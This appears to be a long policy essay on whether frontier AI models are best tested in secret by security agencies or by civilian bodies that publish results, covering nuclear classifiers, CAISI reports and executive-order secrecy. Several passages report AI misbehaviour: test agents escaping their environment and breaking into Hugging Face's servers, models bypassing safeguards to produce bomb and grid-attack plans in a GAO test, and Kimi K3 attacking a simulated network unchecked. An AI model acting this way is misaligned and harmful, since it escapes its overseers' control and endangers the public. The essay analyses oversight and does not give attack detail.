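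The value of a record of no false alarms depends on how many innocent prompts the testers tried. Suppose they tried 100, chosen at random from innocent queries. If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *f*)^100, which is about 5% when *f* is 3%. So 100 clean results rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million innocent queries.

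| Innocent prompts tested, with no false alarm | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | False alarms per million innocent queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Anthropic did not say how many of its prompts were innocent, but its error rates give an estimate. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every mistake was a harmful prompt it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and mistakes made up 3.8% of all labels, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the figures come from a set of roughly 300 prompts, about 80 were innocent, which puts the test in the top row of the table.

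The difference matters because genuine attempts to build a bomb must be very rare. Given a million innocent nuclear queries and 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would also flag 30,000 innocent queries, so only about one flag in 300 would be real. At a rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 innocent queries, so roughly half the flags would be real. A test of 80 or 100 prompts that produces no false alarms is consistent with either rate.

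The classifier may still be a good one, since its true false-alarm rate may be far below 3% and the later review step removes some of the false alarms. But artificial prompts are not a random sample of real queries, and the flagged conversations about the Middle East show that the real rate isn't zero. The detection rate has a similar weakness, because someone trying to get past the filter will word a request differently from the test prompts.

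These figures also measure only the filter's performance. They don't show whether Claude, without the filter, could give useful help to somebody building a weapon. The NNSA's red-teamers spent a year on that question, and their answer remains secret.

### Does a model have any nuclear secrets to give away?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the classifier is "security theater". In remarks the institute has published, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier protects nothing if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets.

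People have pieced together sensitive material from public sources before. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article on how nuclear secrecy law might apply to AI, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work. If a student could do that, a model trained on much of the public literature might also piece together sensitive material without having seen a secret document.

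The nuclear example also weakens the case for worrying about models. If a student could design a weapon on paper half a century ago, design was never the main obstacle. The experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops thought the main bottleneck was access to high-quality nuclear material, and that guarding and stress-testing the sites that hold it might do more good than testing models. They focused on the security of civilian sites and left out weapon design, partly because working on it requires highly classified information. Even so, their conclusion makes nuclear weapons an odd main example for classified testing, because although secrecy is easiest to justify in this field, a model's knowledge may add the least to the danger there.

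Khlaaf's objection rests on a claim about what Claude can do, and the NNSA presumably has the best evidence on that. If it found nothing useful to a bomb-maker in a year of red-teaming, she is largely right. The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, which suggests that they saw some risk, but they may only have been acting out of caution, and people without clearances can't tell which.

### Other companies and other laboratories

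The Department of Energy, through the NNSA, leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government, according to its June 2025 web page *AI*, which names no companies. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing, which would make nuclear tests of their models possible, but Anthropic's is still the only nuclear-testing partnership that anyone has described in detail.

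OpenAI has worked closely with Los Alamos, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, but its published account is about biological weapons rather than nuclear ones. The two worked with laboratories that do practical biology to assess the risk of people using advanced models to create biological weapons. When OpenAI announced a wider partnership with the national laboratories, it expected this to lead to safety work on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks too, and said that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise. Los Alamos says it also helped assess o1's reasoning abilities.

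Much of the work between AI companies and the weapons laboratories isn't testing for danger. By August 2025 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). In April 2026 Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, helped launch a testing platform for the energy industry. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes how electricity companies and others can upload a model and attack it to see how easily it is manipulated or leaks data. This testing is useful to grid operators but unrelated to nuclear weapons.

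### Do the agencies have the staff and the computers?

The claim about staff is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons. Nobody outside the weapons laboratories has comparable experience, and a civilian centre that hired the laboratories' staff could not let them speak freely. The NSA's advantage in cyberattacks is probably smaller, since many private firms also employ people to find security flaws.

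The NNSA's computers were less ready than the argument requires. The agency admitted in an application for federal funds that its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* records a $28.4 million grant for work starting in December 2025. The grant must also pay for a wildfire-monitoring system and a tool for assessing radiation accidents. In December the NNSA also asked companies and universities for ideas on classified environments for developing and running AI, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports.

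By mid-2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had its first cloud system approved across the agency for secret and Restricted Data, which it developed with Amazon Web Services. Amazon had also helped prepare Claude for government use in 2024. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said his agency had been the leading customer for the world's fastest computers for 30 years, but that with AI the government "can no longer set the pace", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

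Supporters can answer that an agency can buy computers but not decades of weapons experience, and that CAISI, with $10 million a year, is hardly better equipped. That seems right, but it means the agencies' advantage lies mainly in their people. A civilian body could in principle borrow some of them, as the 2024 taskforce was meant to do.

### Mythos and the classified systems

Supporters of classified testing gained an example from cybersecurity in June 2026, when an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems and that it had found weaknesses within hours. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to help secure critical software.

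The official added that finding the weaknesses within hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. A flaw may lie behind other defences, or may let an attacker crash a program without taking control of it. Anthropic measures the two skills separately, and its card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the newer model had improved at finding flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

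Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already given a more dramatic account at a hearing on 11 June. He said that Mythos had needed hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems", and named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The official described a model producing a list of weaknesses, whereas Warner described it getting into the systems. The same month, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and company leaders wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good", though not uniquely good, at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. Their opinion of the models in general makes Warner's version conceivable, but it isn't evidence about those particular systems. His version is also second-hand. The official's narrower claim is safer to rely on, although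 it comes from one anonymous person.

On either account, only the government could have arranged this test, because nobody else could lawfully connect a model to those systems. A full report of the results would also have shown foreign intelligence services where to attack, at least until the government had made repairs. Both the target and the findings were secret, so the case for classification is stronger here than for a hacking exercise on made-up software.

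Yet the public did learn the main result, or a version of it, and neither the official nor Warner identified a system or a flaw. An authorised statement of two or three sentences could have reported the result without those details and made clear whether Mythos found weaknesses or broke in.

### Secret questions and public conclusions

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the questions, the marking scheme and the detailed results. They are much weaker for the conclusion, because a tester can keep every question secret and still tell the public whether a model passed.

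Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports results for biological tests but not for nuclear ones. In one biological test, experts used the model to help plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Before the trial, Anthropic set a warning level of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per plan, on average, out of a possible 18. The plans averaged 5.8, down from 8.36 with an earlier model. Readers can see that the model was getting closer to the warning level but had not reached it, without learning how to make a virus. On nuclear risk, the card describes the partnership with the NNSA and says that Anthropic does not publish the results. The table of contents of the Opus 5 card, from July 2026, lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones.

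Supporters reasonably answer that a verdict can reveal sensitive information. If the NNSA publicly cleared nine models and stayed silent about a tenth, thieves would know which one to steal. That is a good reason to wait until the developer has strengthened its safeguards and security, but it doesn't justify permanent silence, especially about a model that millions of people can already question.

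Without a published verdict, the public has to rely on what the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls "institutional faith". The NNSA has already turned a year of secret red-teaming into a list of indicators that a private company could use, and a one-sentence verdict on a model would disclose much less than that list.

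## The case for civilian testing and published results

Most supporters of civilian testing want testers to publish their methods and findings, not just a one-sentence verdict. They argue that scientists can find mistakes in a test they can read, and that hospitals, banks, state governments and foreign allies can't prepare for a model whose abilities nobody has described to them. They also expect publication to make developers more careful about what they release and more honest about what it can do. Their political argument is that officials who make decisions that affect everyone should give their reasons in public.

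Few advocates of civilian testing want everything published, and the dispute is about how much has to be secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes most of EO 14409 but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

### What CAISI published

CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, but by May 2026 it had published only about five reports on particular models. It published at least one more in July. People sometimes mistake the number of completed evaluations for the number published.

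| Published | Model | What the report covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US), tested with UK AISI | Biology, cyberattacks, software development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (US), tested with UK AISI | Biology, cyberattacks, software development |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models (China) | Abilities, security weaknesses, censorship |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | Abilities, censorship, number of downloads |
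| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Abilities in five fields, cost |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (China), tested with UK AISI | Cyberattacks |

CAISI has not published most of its evaluations. Its five reports cover about one in eight of the 40 evaluations, or closer to one in six if CAISI counts each model separately, because the September 2025 report covered three models.

Both reports on American models date from the Biden administration. NIST lists no later one in the centre's news up to June 2026, so CAISI had apparently gone 18 months without publishing a report on an American model when officials told it to stop. This weakens the claim that the halt ended public scrutiny of the American companies. The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had promised no public transparency, and the public got very little after 2024.

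Some results for American models did become public indirectly, because CAISI used those models for comparison. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and DeepSeek's model solved about 32%. Someone defending a bank's network might reasonably care more about GPT-5.5's score than about DeepSeek's.

The halt wasn't total either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about six weeks after the first reports that CAISI had been told to stop. So the Associated Press slightly overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The main loss was the reports CAISI might have written about American models in 2026, when their cyber abilities had begun to alarm the government.

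### Tests that outsiders can check

The May 2026 report shows what an outside scientist can do with a published evaluation. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI explained that DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to a set of tests beforehand, some of them unpublished. V4 Pro did worse on several of these that DeepSeek had left out.

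CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values that best fit the results, and CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where 200 points multiply the odds of success by three. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On the same task, then, Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 more than ten times.

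A sceptical reader can find plenty to dispute in CAISI's finding. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on one of the two science tests. It fell behind mainly on hacking, one of the software tests and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, so the single test of abstract reasoning counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics and science would calculate a much shorter lag. CAISI also disclosed that it had estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. None of this makes the finding wrong, but readers can see how far it depends on CAISI's choices, which they can't do with the NSA's benchmark.

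Methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are especially unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods only check whether an agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. An agency testing in private might keep using older methods with nobody outside to point out the problem.

Defenders of the NSA can reply that people with security clearances could provide the competent criticism that science needs, and that CAISI also kept some of its own questions private. Both points are fair. There is also little evidence of outsiders correcting CAISI's work, since none of its reports on Kimi K2, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 mentions an error that an outside reader found. But publication brings in critics whom the tester didn't choose, including the developer's competitors, who have the strongest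 motive to look for mistakes.

### Who needs the findings

Published test results can give defenders advance warning, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw it. The assessment appeared four days before that planned date.

The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it during the tests.

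The person who runs a small hospital's computers could act on this without knowing any of the test questions. Attacks that had needed a skilled person would soon need only a way into the network and a free download, so it would make sense to close off the ways in. The report also disclosed its limits. The simulated network had no defenders, actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since it fits a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

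The obvious objection is that publishing results also informs criminals. From the report, they could learn which free model was best at hacking and that it would not refuse. Withholding this information would have made little difference, because they could have downloaded the model a few days later and tried it on ExploitBench, a public test that the assessment used. The objection is stronger for closed American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so a detailed account would describe abilities that ordinary users can't easily reach. If a test finds an unrepaired flaw in real software, publishing the details before there is a patch would help attackers. The argument for informing defenders is therefore much stronger for summaries of what a model can do than for the particular flaws it has found.

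Foreign governments have the same need. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists US allies among those left guessing how the new American procedure works. Hickok doubts that many would trust the NSA, which to them is a foreign spy agency, to certify AI systems for them. Britain may manage without published results because it can run its own tests and has a close intelligence relationship with the United States. A bank in Brazil or a health ministry in Kenya has fewer ways to check an AI system.

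In November 2026 American organisations were complaining about outages caused by patches for flaws that AI had found, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The outages hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, and Democrats in Congress said the administration had been slow to explain them. Published evaluations might have given companies some reason to prepare for a rush of patches, though they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the outages.

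### Pressure on developers

The Associated Press article that Broadband Breakfast carried compares AI testing with car safety. A federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. Buyers can avoid a car that does badly, and the maker has a reason to improve the next one. The V4 Pro report could help buyers in a similar way, since a company that had read only DeepSeek's figures would have thought the model six months more advanced than CAISI did.

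The comparison with car crash tests is weaker than it looks because AI developers can refuse some tests. Car makers can't, since the agency can buy a car. CAISI could likewise test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model or one without its safeguards. A developer that expects an embarrassing report may decline, and then the government learns nothing. This seems to be the best practical argument against requiring publication while testing is voluntary.

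Companies don't always seem to react this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited UK AISI in their system cards with finding vulnerabilities. A developer can fix a flaw first and then mention it as proof of its diligence, but the developer still decides what the public hears.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a different argument for publication, based on American competitiveness (Budd, 2026). Writing on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, he argued that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the American companies and institutes that test models. He also valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and its reports of security flaws in DeepSeek's models, because they help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

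Budd praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and didn't object to its role. He wanted it to work with CAISI, whose research he asked officials to publish "to the extent possible", wording that lets them withhold whatever they consider sensitive. Four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) stated the request more bluntly. The Kimi K3 report, the kind of publication he had praised, came out less than four weeks after his letter, though nothing shows that the letter prompted it. His argument offers much less support for publishing the dangers of American models, because both evaluations he cited were of Chinese models and the national advantage he describes comes largely from publicising the faults of Chinese models.

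### Reasons given in public

Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares the June order with how the government approves drugs, checks vehicle safety and grants environmental permits. Officials in those fields publish at least some of their criteria or take public comments, and they leave records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine. She finds no equivalent in EO 14409. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Smaller companies and academic researchers also have no way to check that the NSA applies its secret threshold consistently.

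Her comparison leaves out the risk that publishing the tasks in a hacking test could help somebody train a model to hack, whereas publishing how regulators tested a drug carries no similar risk. But the government could still do most of what she asks without revealing any tasks. It could say how officials choose the threshold, how many models they have reviewed and how a company can contest a decision.

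Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He also thinks the government weakens independent checks when it lets companies police their own models without making its own role clear. He said decisions of such consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

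According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on a power that nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 became available again first to a group of "trusted partners", but the government has not published their names or the criteria for selecting them. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

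Officials could answer that the danger was urgent, and that a full explanation would have told attackers what the models could do. Urgency is a good reason to act before explaining, but not to say nothing once the bureau has lifted the controls. Officials could also point out that members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but those members can't repeat what they hear to the businesses that lost the service.

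### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing to obtain some of these reasons under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. On 7 August 2026 it asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the voluntary framework and related records. On 1 September it sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

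Some details had leaked by then. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. A smaller developer that wasn't invited could not tell whether the rules applied to it.

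Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for classified information, and that its requests don't cover the benchmark or the threshold. After narrowing the requests in September, it wants four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle

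It asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the agencies' work, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release could bring another secret decision. Gold Eagle depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. Congress had to decide whether to extend it without seeing the programme's terms.

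The complaint also uses a recent case to show the value of openness. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis based on about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers now working on the problem can't tell whether the government tests for it. The case can also support the other side, because the public learned about it from private organisations without any government report. But OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood, and a company can limit what such evaluators see or stop inviting them.

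Some of the complaint's language goes further than its evidence. It describes officials "deciding which models may be released", but the June order doesn't give them that power. Officials used export-control law to exercise that power over Anthropic, so even the full text of the framework might not explain that episode.

On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, and Bot Mutiny's summary shows that it had found little matching the four requests. The government's list contains nothing described as terms for Gold Eagle. The only record the government cites for legal authority is the May draft of an executive order, which it withholds as privileged. To withhold the framework itself, it cites national security, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and an exemption for privileged documents, such as internal deliberations and presidential communications. The protection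 for deliberations normally covers drafts and advice, so it fits poorly with a document that the White House has called finished. No ruling was known by early November.

In September, Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right had also asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

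### Does classification spread?

Supporters of publication fear that a secret benchmark will make everything around it secret too. Their best historical evidence comes from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in 1994 and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. In a unanimous 1997 report, the bipartisan commission accepted that the government needs secrets but found that officials too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy, rather than to protect intelligence work and other sensitive matters.

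The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation. People can see ordinary rules and complain that there are too many, but they can't see how much is kept secret. Officials also have an incentive to classify more, since they may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but rarely suffer for classifying something harmless. The commission wanted Congress to put the system under a statute with clearer limits, but Congress never did.

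These findings are nearly 30 years old, and many of the records behind them date from the Cold War. The findings suggest that overclassification is likely in general, but they can't show that any particular AI record is wrongly classified.

The framework, which the White House treated as unclassified in August, may be such a case. In October the government said that releasing the records it was withholding on national-security grounds, including the framework, could cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the three official levels of harm. The government also withheld the 28 messages about trusted partners on this ground, although an exemption for commercial secrets might protect names from customer lists well enough without any claim of danger to the country.

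The secrecy may have an innocent explanation, since the seven pages could describe parts of the benchmark, and a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would tell foreign spies where to look for it. Even then, the Act requires the government to remove those passages and release the rest if the two can reasonably be separated, but the government says they can't be. Judges in these cases may read the disputed records in private, so someone outside the executive branch could check that claim without publishing any of the framework.

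## The case for secret tests with outside checks

People who take the middle position would let testers of frontier models keep their material secret, but have someone else check the standard they apply, the conclusion they reach and the decision that follows. A judge can do something similar by reading a disputed record in private to check the government's claims about it without publishing any of it.

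Keeping test questions secret doesn't require a security agency. In July 2026 NIST started its AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers haven't seen. NIST keeps the data in a "sequestered" environment and provides common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme grades performance in selected areas. Outside checks are harder to arrange when the material is classified, because the checker also needs a clearance.

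### The Federation of American Scientists proposal

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a plan to repair EO 14409 without undoing it. The Federation objects mainly to the NSA's Director both setting the standard for a covered frontier model and deciding which models meet it. If the benchmark has a fault, no outside expert is in a position to catch it. The plan keeps the benchmark classified and leaves the final decision with federal agencies, but adds an assessor and published rules.

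The assessors would be Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, research organisations that the government pays under long contracts for work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can easily do. The Defense Department would choose which centres qualify. The Federation names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
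- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies that run the benchmark. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered.

In the hospital example, an engineer at one of these centres would examine the evidence before the NSA's Director ruled on the model, and might notice that the testers had used outdated software.

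The published rules would set out who qualifies as a trusted partner. NIST would write them after consulting the Directors of the NSA and CISA. The Federation wants the criteria to be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on what an organisation does, such as maintaining software that hospitals rely on. Because the criteria would be public, a software maker that isn't on a developer's customer list could see whether it qualifies and complain if officials passed it over. This half of the plan would be much easier to adopt than the other, because it needs no new clearances and reveals nothing about the benchmark.

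### The comparison with cloud services

The Federation models its division of labour on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies put their data on them. An outside assessor examines each service, and federal officials decide whether to authorise it. In a standard report, the assessor documents the service's technical, operational and management capabilities and attests that it is ready for the authorisation process, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP updates readiness assessment report guide, templates for 3PAOs*.

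The FedRAMP comparison shows that an assessor can do the technical work while officials keep the decision, but it fits less well in other ways. FedRAMP's assessors check services against published security controls, so a cloud company can prepare for the assessment and dispute it, whereas an AI developer can't read the NSA's benchmark. Cloud companies also normally hire and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to please them. The Federation's plan avoids this by using government-funded centres.

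FedRAMP's record also shows the risk of delay. Cloud companies complained that the process was too expensive and slow, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP announces new approach to assessing security of cloud services providers*, and at one point the programme had to assign nearly all its staff to a backlog. After a reform, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cut its final review to less than 30 days. Even a review that fast could use up most of the 30 days the government has with a covered model.

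The Federation admits that adding another assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The argument is persuasive about the buildings but less so about the staff, because engineers who can judge how well a frontier model can hack are scarce, and those at the centres already have other work.

### What a second evaluator adds

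A second evaluator helps more when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 models are dangerous and each of two evaluators misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second evaluator misses about 20% of the 20 that the first missed, so only about 4 go undetected.

Now suppose half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a kind of attack that neither thought to test. Both evaluators miss those 10 models. Each also misses 10 of the remaining 90, or about 11%, and if these misses are independent, both miss about one more model. In total, both evaluators miss about 11 models, nearly three times as many as before.

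In general, if each evaluator misses a share *m* of the dangers and a fraction *s* of its misses come from the shared blind spot, the share that both miss is

*sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)² / (1 − *sm*)

| Part of each evaluator's misses that is shared | Dangers out of 100 that both miss, if each misses 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A quarter | 7 |
| Half | 11 |
| Three quarters | 15 |
| All | 20 |

A less skilled evaluator can therefore give the better second opinion. One that missed half of all dangers, but independently of the first evaluator, would leave 10 undetected. That is slightly fewer than the evaluator that was as skilled as the first but shared half its blind spots. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the miss rate of the NSA's benchmark or of any rival to it. Still, the Federation should probably care less about whether a centre is as good as the NSA than about whether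 it would catch dangers the NSA misses.

A second evaluator also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and their errors are independent, officials who act on a flag from either will hold up 19% of harmless models. If officials act only when both flag a model, the second evaluator can't catch dangerous models that the first missed.

Independent tests also take time to build. A centre could report quickly by rerunning the NSA's benchmark, but it would inherit any gap in the questions. Building its own test would avoid this. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so the centres would need to have their tests ready long before a company submitted its model.

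UK AISI and the security company Irregular have already tested the same model separately, and both found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, produced with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. A flaw in one evaluator's setup would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in the other's.

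### Who can already check a secret agency

The NSA already answers to several outside bodies. They have more power over it than an assessor would, but none exists to check technical tests.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Secret briefings and documents on intelligence activities, about which the law requires the executive to keep them informed | Testimony and papers, by subpoena; changes in behaviour, through the budget |
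| Inspectors general | Most records of the agency they oversee | Documents from contractors and others; on policy they can only recommend |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records of most federal agencies, but much less from intelligence agencies | It can sue many agencies for records, but not over intelligence activities that the President has designated |
| Courts | Whatever the parties submit, including secret records that a judge reads in private | Binding orders, but only in a case that somebody is entitled to bring |

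Members of the intelligence committees can learn about a problem in secret briefings and be unable to tell anyone outside them. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he couldn't correct the answer without revealing the programme. The public learned about it that June from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. A senator who disagreed with the NSA's verdict on an AI model could also be unable to explain why in public.

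Inspectors general have a better record of finding errors in secret work. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff compared the applications with the FBI's own files, and he published most of what they found. An inspector general could similarly compare the conclusion of a model evaluation with the test logs. But the President can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the one at the Defense Department.

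The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the Page applications, had seen none of those errors. It usually hears only the government's side, but it has sometimes ruled against the NSA. In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that part of the agency's collection of internet traffic violated the Fourth Amendment because it took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA then changed its procedures. Bates was able to rule on the problem because the government had told him about it, and he complained that this was the third time in under three years that officials had corrected a substantial misstatement about a major programme.

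No court reviews the NSA's decisions on covered models in this way. Protect Democracy's lawsuit could make some records of the process public, but a judge in a freedom-of-information case decides what the government must release, not whether a model is dangerous.

The GAO mostly acts when somebody in Congress asks. David Walker, then its head, told senators in 2008 that the GAO had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because Congress wasn't sending requests. The June order gives the GAO no role, which Hickok objects to, but members of Congress can still request a review. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a letter of 17 March asking the GAO to look at AI and terrorism. A request about the NSA's benchmark might run into the limits on what the GAO can see, but it would at least put any refusal by the NSA on record.

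Most of this checking consists of reading files. A reader can find that a conclusion doesn't match the logs. But if a test left out the dangerous question, its logs will still be consistent, so somebody also has to try the model to find what the test missed.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026 GAO staff opened accounts on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, and tried to plan attacks with the chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI products in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The GAO reported on the test in November 2026, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes the method and results.

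The staff ran one test on each of four models. Two tests produced plans for a vehicle bomb and two produced plans for a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. All four models suggested a place in a major US city, and three suggested a time. Safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the staff got around them on all four models. The GAO then showed the plans to experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

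The GAO published its conclusions and all four companies' replies, but withheld the prompts, the recipes and which model had produced which plan. The companies saw more than the public did. OpenAI was able to test the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused the prompts behind three earlier answers that had fallen short of its policies. The companies therefore learned what they needed to repair the fault, and the public learned the GAO's conclusions, while very little was disclosed that would help a would-be bomber.

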